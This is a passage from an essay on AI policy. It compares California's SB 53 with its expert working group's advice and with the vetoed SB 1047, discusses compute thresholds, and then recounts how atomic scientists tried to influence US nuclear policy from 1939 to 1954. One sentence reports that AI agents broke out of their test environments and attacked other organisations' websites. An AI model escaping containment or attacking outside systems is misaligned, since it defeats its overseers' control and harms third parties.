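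Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it to cover much of what the report discussed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to go ahead. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

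### What survived of the advice

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text of the law, so a clause-by-clause comparison is possible. In the table, a "large developer" is a company that has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
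|---|---|---|
| Disclose a model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments at each release | Adopted |
| Disclose how the company protects its model weights | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
| Disclose how much access outside testers had, who paid them, and what they may not reveal | Large developers must state the extent of outside testers' involvement | Weakened |
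| Disclose where training data came from | Nothing, though a separate 2024 law covers part of this | Left out |
| Disclose how people use the models across the economy | Only the intended uses | Mostly left out |
| Protect outside researchers who test models in good faith | Nothing | Left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and perhaps contractors too | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who handle safety risks | Adopted in part |
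| Collect mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Both, with a 15-day deadline for developers, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size, or on computing alone, and make them easy to change | Computing plus company revenue; a state agency may only recommend changes | Weakened |

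SB 53 centres on the safety framework, in which each large developer decides which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. The law sets no safety standard of its own, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules or makes a materially false statement about following them. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though a company that promises little has few obligations under its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model trained with $100 million of computing could have cost up to $10 million.

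SB 53's whistleblower clauses address a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out. An AI company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and many existing whistleblower laws would not protect an employee who reported it. Under SB 53, an employee whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if no law has been broken. SB 53 also makes a company's safety framework binding, so any employee can report a breach of it under California's general whistleblower law.

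If a member of the safety staff shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter. The new protection does not cover telling a newspaper, and it does not help an engineer outside the safety staff who sees something dangerous but lawful.

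Contractors lost their protection late in the process. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July hearing, describes a bill considerably stronger than the final law. That version still protected contractors and required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they were using internally. The committee also added several amendments to bring in more of the working group's advice. Three survived in some form, covering disclosure of the capability levels that trigger precautions, the 24-hour deadline, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents. The final law omits the other two, which required annual outside audits from 2030 and disclosure of whether a developer could shut its model down.

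In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the other changes made "to address opposition concerns". The assessments of internal use became confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which companies the law covers. Unauthorised access to model weights became a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury, so the theft of a frontier model would not by itself require a report. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition to avoid overwhelming the agency with reports, but it seems unlikely that it intended this gap.

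California mostly kept the requirements for companies to describe their own practices, but mostly dropped the requirements that would have let outsiders check those descriptions.

### How much the report changed

The working group had access to policymakers, since the governor commissioned its report and the opening clauses of SB 53 cite it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the bill as enacting the group's recommendations, while the Assembly committee says it enacts "some" of them.

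People on every side of the debate over the bill cited the report. Anthropic supported the bill and argued that it put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size to argue against the bill's revenue threshold. Carol Weiss described this use of research as ammunition, and it makes citations of the report poor evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

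In his veto message, Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it picked out models by cost and computing. SB 53, which he signed, still uses the computing threshold and adds company revenue. If that objection had decided the matter, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires less of companies. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on releasing dangerous models, mandatory audits and new board. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 had been the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, a witness for the bill told legislators that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

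New York's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, which suggests that demand for such laws did not depend on Newsom's working group. This is only rough evidence, because the group's draft was already public and New York's legislators could have read it.

The report probably changed particular clauses, since the committee amended the bill to match it. It may also have made it easier for a governor who had vetoed one AI safety bill to sign another. There is only weak evidence that California would have had no law without the report.

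Some of the dropped provisions then came back. In February 2026 Wiener said mandatory audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom was still governor when he signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. Auditors will have to register with the state, and may not audit a company they have a financial interest in or assess their own earlier work. Neither law requires any developer to be audited.

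Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that these were to include outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, an emergency "kill switch", and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' websites, and the public was alarmed. The state published its recommendations on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and the state's powers in an emergency. They were still proposals in early December.

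This closely fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows. The incidents, rather than any new study, seem to have changed the governor's position. But when the window opened, earlier bills already contained the audits and the kill switch.

### One number in four texts

The second proposal is to regulate a model according to the amount of computing used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For language models, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

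training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters (the model's weights) on 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, with co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI labs, published a white paper on regulating frontier AI. It gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure that October. The order's drafters may have taken the number from the white paper, or both groups may have picked it up from the same conversations. Anderljung later reviewed the draft of the California report, which suggests that this circle of experts is small.

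| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it means | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | The developer must report its training runs and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety protocols, shutdown capability and audits | Newsom vetoed it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | In force |
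| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Published frameworks, release reports and incident reports | In force |

The numerical threshold remained in use after the order that first brought it into government ended, because drafters elsewhere could copy it. A proposal is easier to copy when it fits in one line of a statute, and the working group's more careful advice, to choose a threshold that suits each rule's purpose, does not.

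There are good practical reasons to base rules on the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and so know which rules will apply. Test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users only after its release. Companies that run data centres may also be able to check a developer's figures.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on computing alone. They mainly object that it predicts danger poorly, because it doesn't reflect how a company distributes a model or who comes to depend on it. The computing a model needs also varies widely with the kind of data it handles, such as text or images. Training methods keep improving too. If improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year (an invented rate), a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year could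 be matched next year with 0.8 × 10^26, which is below the threshold.

Developers can also make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, which does not count as training, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which makes it unclear whose computing should count. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning by the developer toward the total, but that solves neither problem. The working group concluded that a computing threshold works best as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. Some commenters on the draft wanted harsher criticism of the thresholds and others defended them as necessary, but all of them accepted that the flaws were significant.

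The EU's version is more flexible. Its regulator can also consider a model's measured capabilities and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold. The panel gives outside experts a standing role in the law, whereas California's working group had finished its job before the legislature voted.

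A model's reach, meaning how many people its owner can make decisions about, is also closer to what matters for concentrated power than the computing used to train it. An interior ministry could monitor a whole population with a model that took a hundredth of the computing needed to meet California's threshold. The threshold identifies the companies that spend the most on training, which are often powerful, but it was never meant to measure reach.

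### Rules that produce their own evidence

Newsom's veto raised a wider problem that the working group calls the "evidence dilemma," a phrase from an international scientific report on AI. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened.

Bommasani and colleagues propose passing rules that generate evidence while the debate continues. Companies would disclose their safety practices, outsiders would test models before and after release, and a government office would collect reports of things going wrong. Researchers would get a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing this requires, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit.

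Several members of the working group developed the idea further in 2025 with academics elsewhere. They wanted outside testers to disclose whether the developer had paid them and whether they were free to publish bad results. They also proposed investing in defences that are worth having whatever AI turns out to do, such as better cybersecurity. Finally, they suggested if-then rules, which governments already use in areas such as disaster planning. Legislators who disagree about when AI will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon could still agree now on what must happen if a specified test shows that it can.

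Critics object that asking for evidence favours whoever holds it. AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, and they keep building, selling and becoming harder to do without while officials wait for studies. Stephen Casper and two fellow computer scientists made this argument in 2025, noting that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. The working group describes the same history and adds that tobacco companies suppressed independent research.

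The reply is that evidence-generating rules impose duties immediately on the party that has the information. Casper and his colleagues also favour such rules. The working group adds that models, simulations and comparisons with past cases can justify action before anyone has observed harm, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do.

This reply answers the objection only if people outside the companies see the evidence and it leads to action. SB 53 does poorly on both counts. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The law has no safe harbour for researchers and no if-then rules. California's history also gives the critics some support. The 2024 request for more analysis led to a year's delay and a weaker law, though lobbying might have had the same result without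 it.

The legislature also left out a requirement that companies or their distributors publish figures on who uses their models and for what, the disclosure that would reveal most about concentrated power. Incident reports might show that a model had helped someone attack a power grid, but not that half of a country's welfare offices had come to rely on one company's model. On a 2024 index of openness that the working group cites, major developers averaged 15 percent on this topic, their worst result.

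### Checks on power and protection from accidents

Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition covers accidents and misuse, so a company could help a government track every journalist in the country without meeting it.

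Two exceptions widen the gap. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it doesn't cover surveillance that federal law allows. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. On its face, this lets the two parties with the most power over a military or intelligence system agree on terms that override the state's safeguards.

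A few provisions check a developer's power. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and safety staff can go to the attorney general without their managers' permission. The confidential summaries about internal use may also matter, because a company's most capable systems may be available only to its own staff, and someone planning to seize power with AI would want that exclusive access. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and the developer can propose its own reasonable schedule for sending them. None of these provisions lets anyone outside the company stop a release.

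The incident reports, security requirements and computing threshold mainly address accidents and misuse. They are worth having for that reason, and good security also makes it harder for a thief or a foreign government to acquire a powerful model. But these measures put no new limits on how the developer and its lawful customers use the model.

A lesser-known California law deals with power more directly. SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It applies regardless of how much computing went into the software. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the law, over the opposition of the Chamber of Commerce. Its main backers were trade unions, whose members had a stake in the result.

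In early December 2026, companies faced little binding federal regulation of this kind. Congress had enacted none of the competing bills on frontier AI that its members had proposed. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation, and SB 53 yields to any federal law that overrides it. In late September 2026, Mondaq reports, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach favouring self-regulation over government oversight. In the resulting voluntary White House accord, companies agreed to bring in outside auditors.

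These auditors could supply some of the verification that California's legislature removed from SB 53. Their value as a check will depend on who chooses them, whether they can publish what they find, and what happens when a company ignores them. A company can withdraw from a voluntary accord, and will be most tempted to do so after a bad audit. A federal regulator with the power to block a release would be a much stronger check, but would also give the executive branch control over which models the public can use. Courts and legislators would therefore need the power to overrule the regulator.

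## Scientists advising a state on its own weapon: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1954

Many of the physicists who advised the US government on the atomic bomb were also building it, in the wartime Manhattan Project. They gave their advice mostly in secret, and only a handful of officials could act on it. California's working group on AI, by contrast, published a draft and took comments, and legislators debated its advice at open hearings. Between 1939 and 1954 the physicists tried repeatedly to influence how the government developed, used and controlled nuclear weapons, and officials often listened to them but seldom did what they asked.

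### The letter of 1939

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction might release neutrons that set off further reactions, in a chain powerful enough for a bomb. In December 1938 a German chemist discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which made Szilard's idea look practical. Szilard had fled the Nazis and feared they would build the bomb first.

Leo Szilard first tried to persuade his colleagues. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, argued that physicists should not publish work on the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, refused, and in April he published measurements showing that uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that German officials held a secret meeting on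 fission a week later.

That August Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it because his name carried more weight. They warned that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one, and they asked for research money. In an accompanying note, Szilard suggested appointing someone as a link between the administration and the physicists, and he evidently had himself in mind. Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, took the letter to the president in late 1939.

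Roosevelt acted at once, but the matter went to a committee under Lyman Briggs, who had spent 40 years in the federal research bureaucracy. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) reports that the committee approved $6,000 and took months to pay it. An Army officer on the committee told Szilard that morale won wars, not weapons. In 1940 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, to warn the White House that if funds did not arrive, Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that the money came soon afterward.

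The large programme began two years after the first letter, and mainly because of the British. In July 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Briggs filed their report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the US to find out why nobody had replied, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence joined him in pressing the case. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, waited until the report reached him through official channels, then took it to Roosevelt and got approval and secret funds in one meeting. By Ord's figures, the US spent over a hundred times as much in the three years after committing to the programme as in the three years before.

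Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for MIRI, an institute that researches risks from advanced AI. She found that Szilard and Einstein did alert Roosevelt and prompt the Briggs committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Ord gives Szilard more credit, as the person who did most to get the government involved. The two views are compatible, since their letter to Roosevelt helped secure money for early experiments. But Ord also thinks it very unlikely that the US would have had a bomb during the war without British help, so the letter probably made little difference to when the bomb was ready.

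In 1941 Roosevelt also decided that he would make policy on the bomb himself, with advice from the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss policy at all. One result of their persuading the state to take fission seriously was that they lost any say in what it did next.

### Bohr's appeal and Rotblat's exit

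Niels Bohr, probably the most famous living physicist after Einstein, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the bomb. He worried most about the arms race that would follow the war. He proposed that the US and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and open talks on putting atomic energy under international control.

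Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill rejected his proposal outright, but Roosevelt seemed to agree with it. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's Hyde Park estate and signed a note rejecting the proposal, according to CERN Courier. They also agreed to put Bohr under surveillance. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) quotes Churchill telling an adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

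Perhaps Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, and Churchill then talked Roosevelt out of it. Or Roosevelt may have been telling a distinguished visitor what he wanted to hear. A memoir or a meeting record would look the same in either case. Bohr's proposal looks better in hindsight, because Soviet spies had already penetrated the project and telling Stalin that it existed would have given away little. It is much less clear whether telling him would have prevented an arms race.

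When Einstein heard that Bohr had failed, he suggested that he and Bohr themselves inform leading scientists in other countries. Bohr thought they should respect wartime security, and they did nothing.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the Manhattan Project in 1944. Like many of the refugees who worked on the bomb, he had joined to make sure that Hitler did not get it first, but that year US intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told a dinner party at Los Alamos that the project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Von Hippel describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

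Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. At its peak the project employed about 0.2 percent of the American workforce, and it could easily spare one physicist. He also could not explain himself to a public that did not know the project existed, which makes his departure an extreme case of Albert Hirschman's point that exit reveals little about what went wrong. If Rotblat had any influence on nuclear policy, it came later, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met to discuss arms control. This was what Hirschman called voice, though leaving the project early may have given it some moral authority.

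### Four months in 1945

Szilard also wanted to warn Roosevelt about a postwar arms race, and in March 1945 he again got Einstein to write on his behalf. Roosevelt died in April before seeing the letter. Szilard reached Harry Truman's White House through the new president's old associates in Kansas City, but Truman referred him to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state. In May Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey visited Byrnes at his home in South Carolina.

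Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The Cabinet proposal probably hurt the rest of Szilard's case, because he was asking Byrnes to share his authority while also trying to change his mind.

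At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard worked, the director Arthur Compton allowed the physicist James Franck to organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications. Franck and six colleagues, Szilard among them, finished their report on 11 June. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable, and recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations instead.

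The report went to the Interim Committee, a group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that advised on the bomb's use. The committee asked its scientific panel whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. The panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The four, whom Ord describes as reluctant, answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

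Von Hippel objects that the committee asked four eminent physicists only about Japan, when Franck's group had written mainly about how the Soviet Union would react. The physicists' honest technical answer therefore settled a political argument they had not been asked to consider. The public heard nothing of the dispute. *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) reports that the government censored the dissenting report.

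Szilard's last attempt before Hiroshima was a petition to Truman. An early version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war and drew 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the US had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

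Compartmentalisation, the rule that people learned only what their own job required, limited how many people could sign the petition, because many employees did not know they were making a bomb. The military stopped the petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply such pressure.

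Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he then used to stop it. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. Ord believes instead that Byrnes blocked it, but in both accounts Truman never saw it.

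The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. The first nuclear test had taken place the day before, and the chemist Lilli Hornig, who worked at Los Alamos, thought the military had decided to use the bomb well before then. But signing had consequences for the scientists. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many had left the project. Few of them stayed in weapons work after the war. Some could not get security clearance, and others no longer wanted it.

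### Civilian control

On 6 August 1945 the public learned that the bomb existed, and Congress had to decide who would run nuclear research in peacetime. The War Department drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October. Younger scientists feared that the bill would put even university research under military secrecy, but Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly.

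The younger scientists formed groups at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and elsewhere and sent representatives to Washington. Within a month they had a small office staffed by volunteers, and they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Reporters and members of Congress were keen to meet them. Szilard also campaigned in the press and in Congress. By the end of the year the May–Johnson bill had stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced an alternative that gave control to a civilian commission. His bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

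Von Hippel calls this a success for the scientists. He is not a neutral witness, since he is a physicist who spent much of his own career on arms control, but the sequence of events supports him. The Army had a bill ready and the support of the country's most famous physicists, and the bill ran into trouble after their junior colleagues arrived in Washington. Groves, who had no reason to flatter the scientists, speculated angrily that Szilard had written the new law, though Groves also loathed Szilard and may have been too quick to see his influence.

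The law moved some power from the Army to a civilian body, which now controlled the technology. But it gave scientists no authority over weapons, and the president alone still decided whether to use them. Most of the campaigners soon went back to research and teaching, and their influence faded along with public interest.

### A plan for international control

Byrnes had thought little of Szilard's ideas in May, but by December he was offering the Soviet Union a plan for international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that he had found the bomb gave him no advantage in negotiations with the Soviets. He adopted a plan from Bush, whose arguments were no better than Bohr's but came when Byrnes needed something new.

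In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee on the subject, and it asked a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer for a plan. They proposed that a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines, refineries and weapons-capable plants. They did not think inspections alone would work, because a country could run a weapons programme under cover of a power programme. The agency's facilities would be spread among countries, so that no state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The US would hand over its bombs in stages.

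This radical idea was close to government policy for a few months, until Truman's delegate to the UN, the financier Bernard Baruch, rewrote it. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto that would have let the Soviet Union block it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the US gave up anything comparable. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan under which the US would destroy its bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

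Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. The two governments distrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better advice would not have fixed either problem. The scientists' draft also relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a weapon, and no such fuel is possible.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

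The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The US government now had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

This time the scientists had an official role. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The committee recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. One reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, which draws on a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, was that restraint would show that the US sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Teller and Lawrence disagreed because they thought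 the race would continue until the US and the Soviet Union settled their political differences, whatever the US decided about one bomb.

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, and the US tested one in November 1952. Eminent physicists had argued for and against it, so he could choose the advice that suited him without seeming to ignore science.

Oppenheimer kept arguing for more openness about the arms race. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that every responsible group with which he had candidly discussed the prospects had come away anxious. He thought the public ought to know the reasons, but added, "I cannot write of them."

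In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that the atomic scientists had campaigned for, revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges cited both his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He was only a consultant by then, so the commission could have stopped consulting him. Revoking his clearance also ended his access to secret information and showed other advisers what might happen to them if they dissented.

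### Must an adviser become the decision-maker?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from the wartime part of this history that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the person making them. Understanding how government works improves the odds, but an adviser still depends on the judgment of whoever holds power.

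Lerangis's essay in Palladium contrasts Bush with Szilard. In 1940 Bush wanted a new wartime research agency that would report directly to the president. He lined up support in the military, Congress and the White House, then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He later admitted that this was an "end run" around the established channels, which he made other scientists use once he was in charge. Bush had an organisation and political skill. He also claimed authority only over developing weapons, and mostly left their use to politicians and generals.

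Bohr's case fits the thesis well, since all he lacked was an official position. Bush's case fits less well. He sat on Roosevelt's small policy group, and in September 1944, the month of the Hyde Park note, he and Conant recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections, which was close to what Bohr wanted. Their advice, like Bohr's, did not change wartime policy. Bush's position gave him great influence over how the US built the bomb but much less over what it did with it.

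Civilian control is the clearest counterexample. The young scientists who opposed the May–Johnson bill got most of what they wanted, even though they held no office and some of the best-connected physicists in the country were against them. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) also credits scientists with real influence on later arms-control treaties. None of this influence was reliable, as Burja and Lerangis could reply, but hardly anyone has reliable influence. Even Truman needed Congress to pass the Atomic Energy Act and Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan.

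On secrecy, however, Grace concludes that Szilard got many sensitive results withheld from publication and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. These results included Fermi's measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists misjudged graphite and relied on heavy water, which the Allies could sabotage. Secrecy may still have had no actual effect. Germany was far behind for other reasons, and Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements that the Germans apparently missed.

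Szilard didn't have to go through an official, because the colleagues he was persuading could decide for themselves whether to publish. That partly supports Burja and Lerangis, since he was addressing the decision-makers directly. It also shows that a scientist can sometimes do more by persuading colleagues than by persuading a president, at least until one colleague refuses, as Joliot-Curie did.

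Their conclusion has a further problem as advice, because becoming the decision-maker may be a good way to get a decision changed but does not add a check on power. In the 1920s Szilard had imagined the Bund, a self-renewing order of gifted people who would guide society and in some sense represent the state. If scientists like him had taken control of nuclear weapons, a small group would still have been deciding for everyone else. These scientists did not always favor restraint, either. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* describes a January 1944 letter in which Szilard urged Bush to seize the world's uranium, by force if necessary.

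### Why one campaign worked

| Attempt | Was the decision still open? | Could the public follow it? | Were officials divided? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Yes | No | Few were interested | A small committee |
| Bohr, 1944 | Yes | No | Briefly, if Roosevelt meant it | Rejected |
| Byrnes meeting, Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Barely | No | Somewhat | Rejected or unread |
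| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly achieved |
| International control, 1946 | Yes, in Washington | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |

The table has only one clear success, so nobody can tell from it which condition mattered most. The campaigns for civilian and international control look the same on all three conditions, but the one for international control failed because it also needed a hostile government to agree. The conditions seem to have made success possible without ensuring it.

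Secrecy let Groves suppress a petition by keeping it on his desk. Once the bomb was public, he could not do that to a campaign in the newspapers. Division within the government helped the scientists because members of Congress who distrusted the Army's May–Johnson bill needed experts to explain what was wrong with it. Division among the scientists was less useful. It did not save the bill, but in 1950 it gave Truman support from respected scientists for building the hydrogen bomb.

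The physicists had the most leverage before they had organised, when fear of Germany gave them a strong reason to keep working. Szilard's threat to publish in 1940 had some force because he knew things the government wanted kept quiet. If a large group at Los Alamos had threatened to leave with Rotblat in 1944, Groves would have had a serious problem, but there is no sign that anyone tried to organise this. By July 1945 the bomb worked, and the government could do without almost any individual scientist.

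### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works consistently point out that private companies dominate AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Rotblat could not take his skills to a rival project with better principles. An AI researcher can join a competitor or start a company, so a threat to leave has more force. But AI researchers also have no single decision-maker to persuade, as the atomic scientists had in Roosevelt. If one company agrees to hold back, its rivals can go ahead.

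Truman faced a few large choices about one weapon, whereas companies, agencies and individual users make thousands of smaller choices about AI, most of which never reach a head of government. The advice to become the decision-maker is hard to apply when there are so many decision-makers.

AI is much less secret than the bomb was, and anyone can try its products, so researchers should find it easier to reach a public audience. But the atomic scientists got their audience because the bomb had just destroyed two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a future technology may not produce such a visible example of its dangers before governments have to act. They add that AI has far more economic uses than nuclear technology had in the 1940s, and that outsiders can monitor nuclear tests and materials more easily than software.

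Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, since knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The comparison is also closer for some kinds of AI work than for others. A researcher who builds a classified system for a defence ministry has one customer, cannot take a complaint to the press, and needs a security clearance that the customer can withdraw. That position is similar to Szilard's, even though the researcher's employer is a private company.

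## Expert communities that work across borders

Leo Szilard and his colleagues wanted the United States to show restraint, which would work only if the Soviet Union did the same, but they could not talk to Soviet physicists during the war. By the 1960s scientists from the two countries were meeting regularly, and some of them advised their own governments. When experts in different countries give the same advice, governments that distrust each other may find it easier to reach an agreement. The best-known example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two countries agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles.

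### How experts shape what governments want

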